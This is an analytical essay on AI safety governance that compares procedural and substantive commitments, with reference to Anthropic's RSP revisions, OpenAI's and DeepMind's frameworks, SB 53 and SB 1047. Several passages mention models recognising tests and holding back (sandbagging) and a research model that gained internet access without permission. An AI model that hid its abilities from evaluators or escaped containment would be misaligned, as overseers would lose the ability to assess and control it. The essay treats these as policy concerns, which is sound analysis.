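The political economists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast give a less flattering account of procedure in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which extends an argument they first made in 1987. They argue that US legislators fight so hard over the procedures of agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency because procedures let them control policy without constantly watching the agency. Legislators who know what policy they want can write it into the law. They can't do this when the best policy depends on obscure information or changing knowledge, but they can still arrange the agency's procedures so that its decisions favour the groups the law was meant to serve.

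The main reason people give for entrenching procedures in AI policy is also that knowledge changes, so it's worth asking which groups those procedures would favour.

The authors call this stacking the deck, and their clearest example is the burden of proof. Under the American rules they discuss, a drug's maker had to prove it safe before selling it, whereas a regulator who wanted to keep a chemical off the market had to prove it dangerous. If the evidence about a drug and a chemical was equally poor, the chemical could be sold and the drug couldn't. Funding also matters, because an agency that can pay for its own research depends less on what well-organised industries choose to tell it.

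An AI policy's procedure could favor one side in the same way. Suppose one law requires a developer to show that its model is acceptably safe before release, and another allows the release unless a reviewer shows that the model is dangerous. Both laws require evaluation, published reasons and outside review. When the tests are inconclusive, as they increasingly are, the first law stops the release and the second allows it. People with opposed views of the risk are therefore likely to fight over who bears the burden of proof, which makes it harder for them to agree on a procedure.

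McCubbins and colleagues also argue for procedures on the basis of timing. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president, who can each veto a new law, agree on a compromise. The agency then adopts a different policy that the president prefers. The president will veto any law that restores the compromise, so the compromise is lost even though everybody can see what the agency did and nobody's preferences have changed. The threat of correcting the agency afterwards is therefore weak, and legislators do better to slow it down beforehand. If the agency has to announce its plan, invite comments and answer them, opponents have time to act before the new policy is in place.

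Releasing a model creates a similar problem. Once thousands of businesses depend on it, some people who would have opposed the release will oppose a withdrawal. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model. A procedure that operates before release can therefore be useful even where enforcement after release is poor. For the same reason, a rationale published on the day of release is much less useful than one published a month earlier.

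The same theory gives a reason to doubt that a fixed procedure will keep protecting the same thing. McCubbins and colleagues expect an agency's policy to run on "autopilot", changing as the groups its procedures empower change their minds. If a developer chooses its own reviewers and decides what they may see, the procedure empowers the developer, and thresholds will move with the developer's preferences. Entrenching such a procedure would make this harder to correct.

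Deck-stacking doesn't always work as drafters intend. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency in charge invited public comments before it settled the new rules, and it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the doctors the reform was supposed to help. This is one procedure in one reform, and the study acknowledges that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. The result is still a concern for AI policy, because the companies with the most to lose from a strict threshold also have the most staff available to respond to a consultation.

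### Do framework constitutions last longer?

Ely's claim about durability is testable, because American states have written many constitutions that vary widely in how much policy they contain. People usually cite James Madison, a main framer of the US Constitution, for the view that short constitutions confined to a framework of government last longer than long, detailed ones. The national constitution seems to support this view.

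Hammons (1999), in *Was James Madison Wrong?*, tested this against all 145 constitutions that the states had used since 1776 and found the opposite, that longer and more detailed constitutions lasted longer. *Madison's Theory of Constitutional Design*, a dissertation on the same 145 documents, explains the method. It separates framework provisions, which set up the principles, institutions and processes of government, from "particularistic" ones, which cover matters that an ordinary statute could, and measures how many years each constitution lasted before it was replaced. Particularistic provisions were associated with longer-lasting constitutions, and none of the several versions of the statistical model supported Madison's theory.

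The dissertation suggests that detailed provisions make a constitution more useful to citizens, and so give them more reason to keep it, by settling disputes and answering questions they care about. If that is right, it is a problem for a safety policy made up only of procedures, because few people will campaign for a review process whose results they have never noticed. A promise never to release a certain kind of model without a certain kind of protection gives employees and customers something definite to defend.

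The finding is evidence against the simple claim that frameworks last and details don't, but it doesn't show that a locked threshold would outlast a locked procedure. The study measures how long whole documents last, so a constitution would count as surviving even if the state had repeatedly amended or deleted a detailed clause in it. Old constitutions have also had more time to accumulate amendments, so if the measured length includes amendments, some of them would be long because they are old. States that write detailed constitutions may also differ in other ways from states that don't.

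Later work reached a different result. *Enshrining policy in a state's constitution means that it is more likely* (LSE, 2016), the author's own summary of that work, reports that constitutions that contain a lot of policy don't last as long as those that focus on the framework of government. The suggested mechanism is political turnover. New legislators inherit policies they dislike and can't easily change, and if enough of them are frustrated, they replace the whole document. A company's management could likewise respond to an awkward threshold by rewriting its entire safety framework.

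Two studies of state constitutions therefore have conflicting results, and neither is much help in drafting AI policy. Evidence on how easy constitutions are to amend may be more useful. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that national constitutions tend to last longer when courts can review laws against them and when they are relatively easy to amend. If a text is too rigid to adjust, people who need a change have to replace it. That suggests entrenching a safety procedure firmly enough that one executive can't drop it before a launch, but keeping it flexible enough that people can fix it without replacing it.

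### Testing methods expire too

The premise that procedures age slowly is weakest for evaluation, the most important one. A law that named a particular test in 2024 might now require developers to run a test that every leading model passes. Developers would still have to run it, but nobody would learn anything from the results. This is partly why Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance.

A test also stops being useful when models can tell that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected before release. Awareness of being tested may already have distorted Anthropic's weapons trial of Claude Opus 4.6.

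Recognition is arguably worse than saturation, because saturation is visible in the scores. A model that recognises a test and holds back can get the same low score as a harmless model. The developer then has no obvious reason to replace the test, and the resulting mistakes all make release more likely.

How long a testing duty lasts therefore depends on its wording. A drafter who wants developers to check for help with biological weapons could write any of these:

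- Run version 3 of a named biology test before release.
- Test for the ability to help with biological weapons before release.
- Before release, show that the model lacks this ability, using methods that would probably have revealed it.
- Take reasonable steps to understand the model's risks.

The first wording will become obsolete when the test does. The second survives a change of test but lets the developer pick one that is easy or no longer informative. The fourth will probably never become obsolete, because it requires so little. The third looks the most durable of the other three. It fixes the question and the standard for a good answer but leaves the method open. If models start to recognise a test, the test no longer meets the standard, and the developer has to find a better one or admit that it can't show what the rule requires. However, somebody has to judge what a method "would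 probably have revealed", and the developer shouldn't be the only judge.

Other parts of a procedure can become outdated. A duty that applies before release made sense when release was the main source of danger, but a model used only inside the company could sabotage the developer's research before any release. A three-month outside review suits a developer that releases one model a year, but if the developer releases a model every two months, the next one will be out before the report on the last is finished.

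### An illustration: drift against bias

Suppose thresholds drift and reviews are biased. Whether a reviewed threshold works better than a locked one depends on which problem is larger. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

In a simple model, the right threshold moves at random with a variance of 1 a year, so one unit is the size of a typical year's movement. A legislature sets the threshold exactly right at the start and locks it. Each year's movement is as likely to be up as down and doesn't depend on earlier ones, so the variances add up. After *t* years, the locked threshold's expected squared error is *t*.

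The alternative is a yearly review that sets the threshold afresh. Its judgement contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also has a lenient bias of *b*, perhaps because the people who run it would like to release the model. Expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the square of the bias:

0.5² + *b*² = 0.25 + *b*²

The review does better once *t* is larger than this.

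| Lenient bias (*b*) | Expected squared error of the review | The review does better after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.81 | About ten months |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Two and a half years |
| 3 | 9.25 | More than nine years |

Bias matters far more than noise here because the formula squares it. Halving the bias from 1.5 to 0.75 shortens the wait by about two-thirds, while removing all the noise with the bias still at 1.5 shortens it by only three months. A drafter with a limited budget should therefore probably make the review independent before making it precise.

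The model ignores changes in the right threshold between reviews, when both numbers are fixed and gain error at the same rate. Counting these changes delays each crossover to the next yearly review, after one, three and ten years. The model also assumes that the legislature sets the threshold exactly right at the start, which a real one wouldn't, and that the right threshold has no steady trend. Dropping either assumption favours the review. If the right threshold also became stricter by one unit a year on average, the locked number's expected squared error would be *t* + *t*², and with a bias of 1.5 the simple crossover would come after about 14 months.

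The bias is unlikely to stay constant. It may grow when a competitor is about to release something, or when models learn to recognise the tests reviewers rely on. With a bias of 0.75, a review would perform better than a one-year-old threshold, but if the bias rose to 3, it would perform worse than even a nine-year-old one.

Squared error treats strictness and leniency alike, which is the model's most serious omission. A threshold that is too strict delays a useful product, while one that is too lenient may let through an AI model that helps to kill a great many people. Suppose a lenient error does ten times as much harm as a strict one of the same size. With a bias of 1.5, nearly all the review's errors are lenient, but only half of the locked number's are, since it drifts either way, so the crossover moves from two and a half years to about four and a half. However heavily lenient errors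 are weighted, the crossover never goes beyond about five years, because the locked number is also too lenient half the time. But that limit depends on averaging errors over many possible futures, and a society experiences only one of them, which could include the catastrophe.

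## What have AI developers fixed in their own frameworks?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, withdrawing a broad promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards and adding several duties to report, explain and consult. This makes the policy the closest thing to a real trial of fixing procedures while leaving thresholds open, though an imperfect one, because Anthropic did little to make the new procedures hard to change.

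### Four versions compared

Anthropic called the first version a public commitment to a concrete framework that would evolve. The table compares it with three later versions, the last of which took effect on July 8, 2026. AI Safety Levels are graded sets of safeguards. The trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management. Anthropic set it up to elect some of its directors and help keep the company to its mission.

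| | 1.0 (Sept 2023) | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (Feb 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to pause | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Same promise, with interim measures allowed and a possible exception if a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Same, plus a statement that Anthropic may pause anyway |
| Safety levels | Classify both models and safeguards | Classify safeguards only | Describe present safeguards only | Same |
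| Interval | New tests after fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | New tests after fourfold growth, or six months of improvements | Risk Report every three to six months | Same, but the report may describe the position up to 30 days earlier |
| Responsible officer | Yes | Yes, with wider duties | Yes, decides with the chief executive | Same |
| Outside review | No required expert input on assessments | Expert input, and a yearly check of procedure | Compulsory under two conditions, and a yearly check of procedure | Same, and also whenever the trust asks |
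| Who approves changes | Board, after consulting the trust | Same | Same | Same |
| What Anthropic publishes | Test results where possible | Key materials, minus sensitive details | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, with redactions | Same, with every redaction disclosed |

Outside review and publication have grown, and the duty to pause has shrunk. The officer and the amendment rule have lasted from the start.

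The interval has changed in both length and type. Version 3 sets a schedule for reports, each with test results for the models it covers, but no amount of growth in a model triggers testing by itself.

Anthropic has also changed what its policy means by catastrophic risk. In 2023 it defined the term as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By 2026 it was using the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and declined to attach a number. Every procedure in the policy applies to catastrophic risk, so narrowing the term narrows them all. It's hard to tell how much narrower the new meaning is, because the weapons thresholds still cover harms well short of extinction.

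### What happened to the promise to pause?

Anthropic described version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide at once, the company could reduce the risk by other means until those safeguards were ready. The commitment depended on other developers' actions in only one case, described in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its share of the added risk would be small.

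Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding standards are in the second group. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI dramatically accelerates research, developers make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor the company's own chief executive could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that point consists mostly of activities: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and Risk Reports that outsiders review.

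Anthropic has kept one substantive minimum standard. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as robust as its present ones, including filters no weaker than the first generation it deployed, though it can change the details.

Two promises to delay also remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

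- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument, it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

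Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor. Both also require good evidence before Anthropic has to delay, so it can carry on if it can't tell how safe its competitors are. The first promise looks especially hard to trigger because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

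### The argument for version 3

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most capable models or influence everyone else. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

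The argument depends on how much good the careful developer does by staying in the race. Suppose, for illustration, that its models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add ten. Continuing is better than stopping only if its research and example remove more than a tenth of the competitors' risk. If its own models add four points, its research and example must remove more than two-fifths. If its presence makes competitors hurry, it could increase their risk instead.

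Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives some evidence that the effect is positive. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. The mechanism is believable, but Amodei has the strongest motive to believe it, and a competitor can show interest in a practice without adopting it.

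The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the bargain is a poor one, because Anthropic is pulling its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices, and the best of those practices are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company doesn't need to lead to set an example. Amodei partly agrees, saying that the race to the top works less powerfully for a company that isn't in front.

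They disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks good to anyone who thinks careful operations can solve the problem and bad to anyone who thinks the problem goes far beyond that. A well-run cycle of testing, criticism and reporting should catch the kinds of mistakes people already know how to look for. But if nobody yet knows how to tell whether a very capable model is safe, the same cycle produces an honest report of that, and version 3 doesn't require Anthropic to stop in response.

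Anthropic's own account of what worked raises a second difficulty. Anthropic counts it as a success that the old policy forced different teams to get safeguards ready, and it introduced a public Frontier Safety Roadmap to preserve that pressure. But the old pressure came from a rule that would have blocked a release, whereas the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

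The early results are better than that might suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its own weapons filters as effectively as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. The work was real and had a stated test, but Anthropic judged the result itself and had expected with moderate confidence to succeed. A goal that conflicts with a product launch would be a harder test.

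### How Anthropic reaches a decision

The centre of the new procedure is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 it works like this:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for internal criticism, and usually also consults outside experts it trusts.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy.
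4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.
5. Anthropic publishes the report, disclosing each redaction and trying to give a brief reason for it.

The report has to describe the threats, the test results and the safeguards, then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one example. It divides its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims, so a critic can point to any claim that fails. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment, but this review isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

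In each report, Anthropic must also list goals it missed, explain departures from the safeguards it described last time, and reconsider earlier decisions to use a new model internally in light of what it has learned since. This is one of the better features of the procedure because it makes the company record what it sees in hindsight.

Usually, two people make the decision and the board and the trust hear about it afterward. The exception is when Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and defends its own models partly by arguing that they add little to it. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The report must then also cover how competitors' models and safeguards compare, how the comparison affected the conclusion, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has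 done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Requiring extra approval here is sensible, since any developer can argue at any time that others are worse. But it creates an awkward incentive to report low risk, because Anthropic needs only two signatures for a report that finds its own risk to be low, and the consent of two more bodies if it admits to a high risk and excuses it by comparison. The policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks, but it contains no test for what counts as a major role, and the officer who approves the report also decides how to interpret the policy.

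Anthropic does not publish a full report with each new model, so a model can be in use for months before one covers it. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a comparable internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model qualifies. None of these documents has to be public before the decision it concerns.

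### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

The second condition makes sense, because a reviewer with full access can check what the public can't see. The first is harder to defend, because a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold is equally impossible for the public to check. And because only the AI research threshold counts, crossing the higher weapons threshold doesn't make review compulsory.

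Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold may not settle the first condition. Zinner points out that in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the company can reach the threshold through its overall pace of progress, while the review condition refers to individual models. On a strict reading, Anthropic could be past the threshold without having a single highly capable model. It may never rely on that reading, but whether review is compulsory now depends partly on how the responsible officer interprets the condition's wording.

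Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if the two conditions are not met. The review can be private, however.

The terms for reviewers are good. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report except for what the law requires Anthropic to withhold or what would endanger its legal rights. They comment on the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

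External reviewers get the report late, though. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, by which time the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later. It can also divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise, as long as someone reads each part. METR's review of the section on automated research is one such partial review. Dividing the report gives each part a more expert reviewer, but nobody outside the company might read the whole argument.

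About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it has followed the main steps. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it can confirm that somebody asked for criticism and that the right people signed, but it doesn't assess whether the criticism was correct or made any difference. It would still catch a skipped step or a missed deadline, and Anthropic has missed a deadline before.

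### Procedures loosen too

In October 2024, a year after the first version, Anthropic published a list of ways it had not followed the policy to the letter. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It had replaced the policy's tests for autonomous work without amending the policy first, though one reading of the text required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The fourth shortfall was the missing safety buffer.

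Anthropic addressed the missing techniques by starting to track such gaps. It addressed the other three shortfalls by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and said the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

This explanation is reasonable. The three extra days had allowed the teams to improve the tests, and a rushed test can wrongly suggest that a model is safe. But Anthropic added three months, far more than a three-day delay required. Two weeks would have covered the delay several times over, and models can improve a great deal in three months. Anthropic could also have hired more testers. The case shows that a procedure can contain a number, and that developers relax such a number under pressure just as they relax a danger threshold.

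The changes during 2026 are smaller and harder to spot. In February, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. By July, it promised only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from colleagues of the people who wrote the report. The closest entry in the change log, for April, mentions a revision to how the company uses internal feedback and describes that set of changes as mostly clarifications. The log doesn't mention the removal of the word "separate."

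Fewer employees now see the complete report. In February, Anthropic committed to sharing the unredacted version with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July, it has only had to share that version with at least 200 people, and the rest receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic argued that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, which is probably true. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version hides too much. This loss seems modest, since at least 200 people could still object.

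The range of models that a report must cover has also narrowed. In February, it included any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, including risks from weapons. In July, only risks from misalignment and automated research counted, so a report could leave out an unreleased model that was unusually capable in biology. Perhaps Anthropic reasoned that such a model can't help outsiders until somebody releases or steals it, but the change log gives no reason for this change.

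Other revisions made the procedure stricter. Anthropic previously only had to consult the trust on the choice of reviewers, but now needs its approval. The trust also gained the power to request reviews and the right to regular briefings, and Anthropic must now disclose every redaction. Taken together, the revisions seem to be adjustments to a new procedure that left management more discretion inside the company but somewhat more supervision from the trust. A company trying to escape its own procedure would probably not have strengthened the one body that management doesn't control.

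### One route for every change

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

This rule has hardly changed since Anthropic announced it in 2023, and it applies to everything in the policy. Raising a danger threshold, lengthening the interval between reports, abolishing external review and changing the amendment rule itself all require the same steps. Anthropic has therefore not entrenched its procedures more firmly than its thresholds.

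The trust can now veto a reviewer, for example, but the board can remove that veto after only consulting the trust. The trust would have some means of resisting because it elects directors, and Anthropic would have to explain itself to employees and the press. Both protections come from outside the policy.

The amendment rule may have lasted because it hinders no one. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so needing the board's approval did not slow it down much. It is not obvious that it should have, since some of those revisions fixed wording that readers had found unclear, and requiring the trust's consent for every such correction might have left the errors in place. A narrower rule could require consent only for changes to the review and publication duties, which would at least treat them differently from the other commitments.

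### A pause that the policy did not require

In November 2026, Amodei announced a series of what he called voluntary and unilateral actions. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests, and begun moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

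So dropping the duty to pause did not mean Anthropic would never pause. Six weeks is a meaningful delay when competitors are only months apart, although smaller-scale research continued and, by Amodei's account, will make up some of the lost time. This is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.

The delay is weaker evidence for the procedure. Amodei presents it as the company choosing a higher standard, and outside the two situations that involve competitors, the policy commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider" pausing. A chief executive with different priorities could have followed every step of version 3.4 and still started training in November. Mowshowitz similarly says that, in general, the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see.

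The same announcement included a new fixed number. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making models more capable. Rojas notes that Amodei recommends at least 60 days for legislation. A company that expects its competitors to ignore a rule has a reason to adopt a milder one than it would want imposed on everybody, so the gap supports Anthropic's collective action argument. It also gives a rough idea of how much safety the company thinks it can maintain if its competitors don't do the same.

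Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic's roadmap set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of development, on the view that rules about dangerous releases may not be enough without one. Until the company writes the steps into its policy, it can end them without asking the board to approve an amendment.

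### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It then had to judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

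The exception in version 3 of Anthropic's policy mostly fixes who must approve and what they must explain. OpenAI's exception also fixes a result, because its safeguards must stay stronger than its competitor's. But that minimum depends on the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would withstand 100 hours of expert attack and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards fail after 10. This requirement alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they withstood only 11 hours. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and once a dangerous model is freely available, almost any one company's contribution looks small. Several companies could each decide that their own contribution was small and together add a lot of risk.

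Under that framework, OpenAI's leadership made final decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and the board could reverse them. Anthropic's arrangement is similar, except that its policy doesn't explicitly let the board overturn an ordinary Risk Report decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a more developed procedure that uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are tied to the decisions they are supposed to affect, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a regular schedule. OpenAI introduced these measures after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11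 days. Because the pause followed an actual containment failure, it is good evidence that OpenAI would stop for an incident, but it doesn't show that a reviewer with a worrying argument could also bring about a pause.

Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. When the capability concerns AI research, the framework extends this to large-scale internal use, which rules written only for public releases would miss. The company's own governance bodies judge whether the safety case is adequate, so the procedure gives outsiders no power to stop a launch. In the February 2025 version, the company also warned that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three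 companies have thus made at least some of their protection conditional on what their competitors do.

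## What do frontier AI laws fix?

Anthropic's board can remove any procedure from the company's policy, and other developers can rewrite their frameworks too. They cannot remove duties that a statute imposes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is almost purely procedural. It requires the largest developers to have a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

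### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". Such a company must:

- write a framework, publish it and comply with it;
- review the framework at least once a year;
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
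- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal use, and the company must describe how it "approaches" each one. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that never uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying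 so, as it could under the Seoul commitments.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size and cause of the harm. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and involves a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. But the law sets no probability of such an incident above which a company must hold a model back. A developer could estimate the chance at 5 percent and still release the model without breaching the law, as long as its own framework allowed this.

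The developer must describe how it assesses whether a model has reached its thresholds, but it chooses the tests and whether to have an outside review. It must justify changes to its framework, but not a decision to release a model, because the model report must include the assessment results but not the reasons for accepting the risk.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. This is probably the law's most important clause, because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, if a framework says the company won't release a model that scores above 40 on a biology test without a certain safeguard, the company would violate the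 law by releasing a model that scores 45 before the safeguard is ready.

- If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty.
- If it first raises the threshold to 50, it can release the model the same day. On a plain reading of the law, it has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons.
- If the framework had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach.

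SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't legally invent a reason for raising a threshold. But it can give a weak one, because the law sets no standard for an adequate justification. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its broad promise to pause. Anthropic had to publish a justification for the change, but didn't need anyone to accept it.

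### The numbers in the statute

SB 53 uses fixed thresholds for compute and revenue to determine who is covered. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only the Legislature can change these numbers, and it doesn't have to act on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations.

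California has therefore entrenched the thresholds that determine who must follow the procedure, while letting each developer change the ones that determine what is too dangerous. This division is odd if the aim is to keep up with changing knowledge, because better algorithms also make compute thresholds outdated. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The committee's analysis lists the removal of this power among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. There is a reasonable argument for leaving such decisions to elected legislators, since moving the threshold can impose duties on companies that had none. But legislators are busy, and an outdated definition stays in force until they act.

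The department's instructions may also lead it to favour compute over better measures. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and how easily they can tell. A count of operations does well on both points, whereas a developer can't be sure what a model can do until after training. The committee expects that the department could still recommend criteria based on capabilities. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

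### The duty California gave up

A year earlier, the California Legislature had passed a bill with nearly the opposite structure. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from events such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

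This commitment was substantive but general, so it contained no danger threshold that could go out of date. If the attorney general sued, a court would have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It could have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have followed its whole protocol and still lost.

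SB 1047 contained plenty of procedure as well:

- The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it, which would have limited the vagueness that SB 53 permits.
- Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have read their unredacted reports.
- A state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a nine-member board.

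SB 1047 thus fixed the standard for danger and made the compute thresholds easy to revise, while SB 53 does the reverse. SB 1047 also would have imposed larger penalties. A violation that caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could have cost up to 10 percent of the price of the computing used to train the model, and a later violation up to 30 percent. For a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

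Besides demanding empirical evidence, Governor Newsom (2024) argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards even to basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, and wrote that regulation had to keep pace with the technology.

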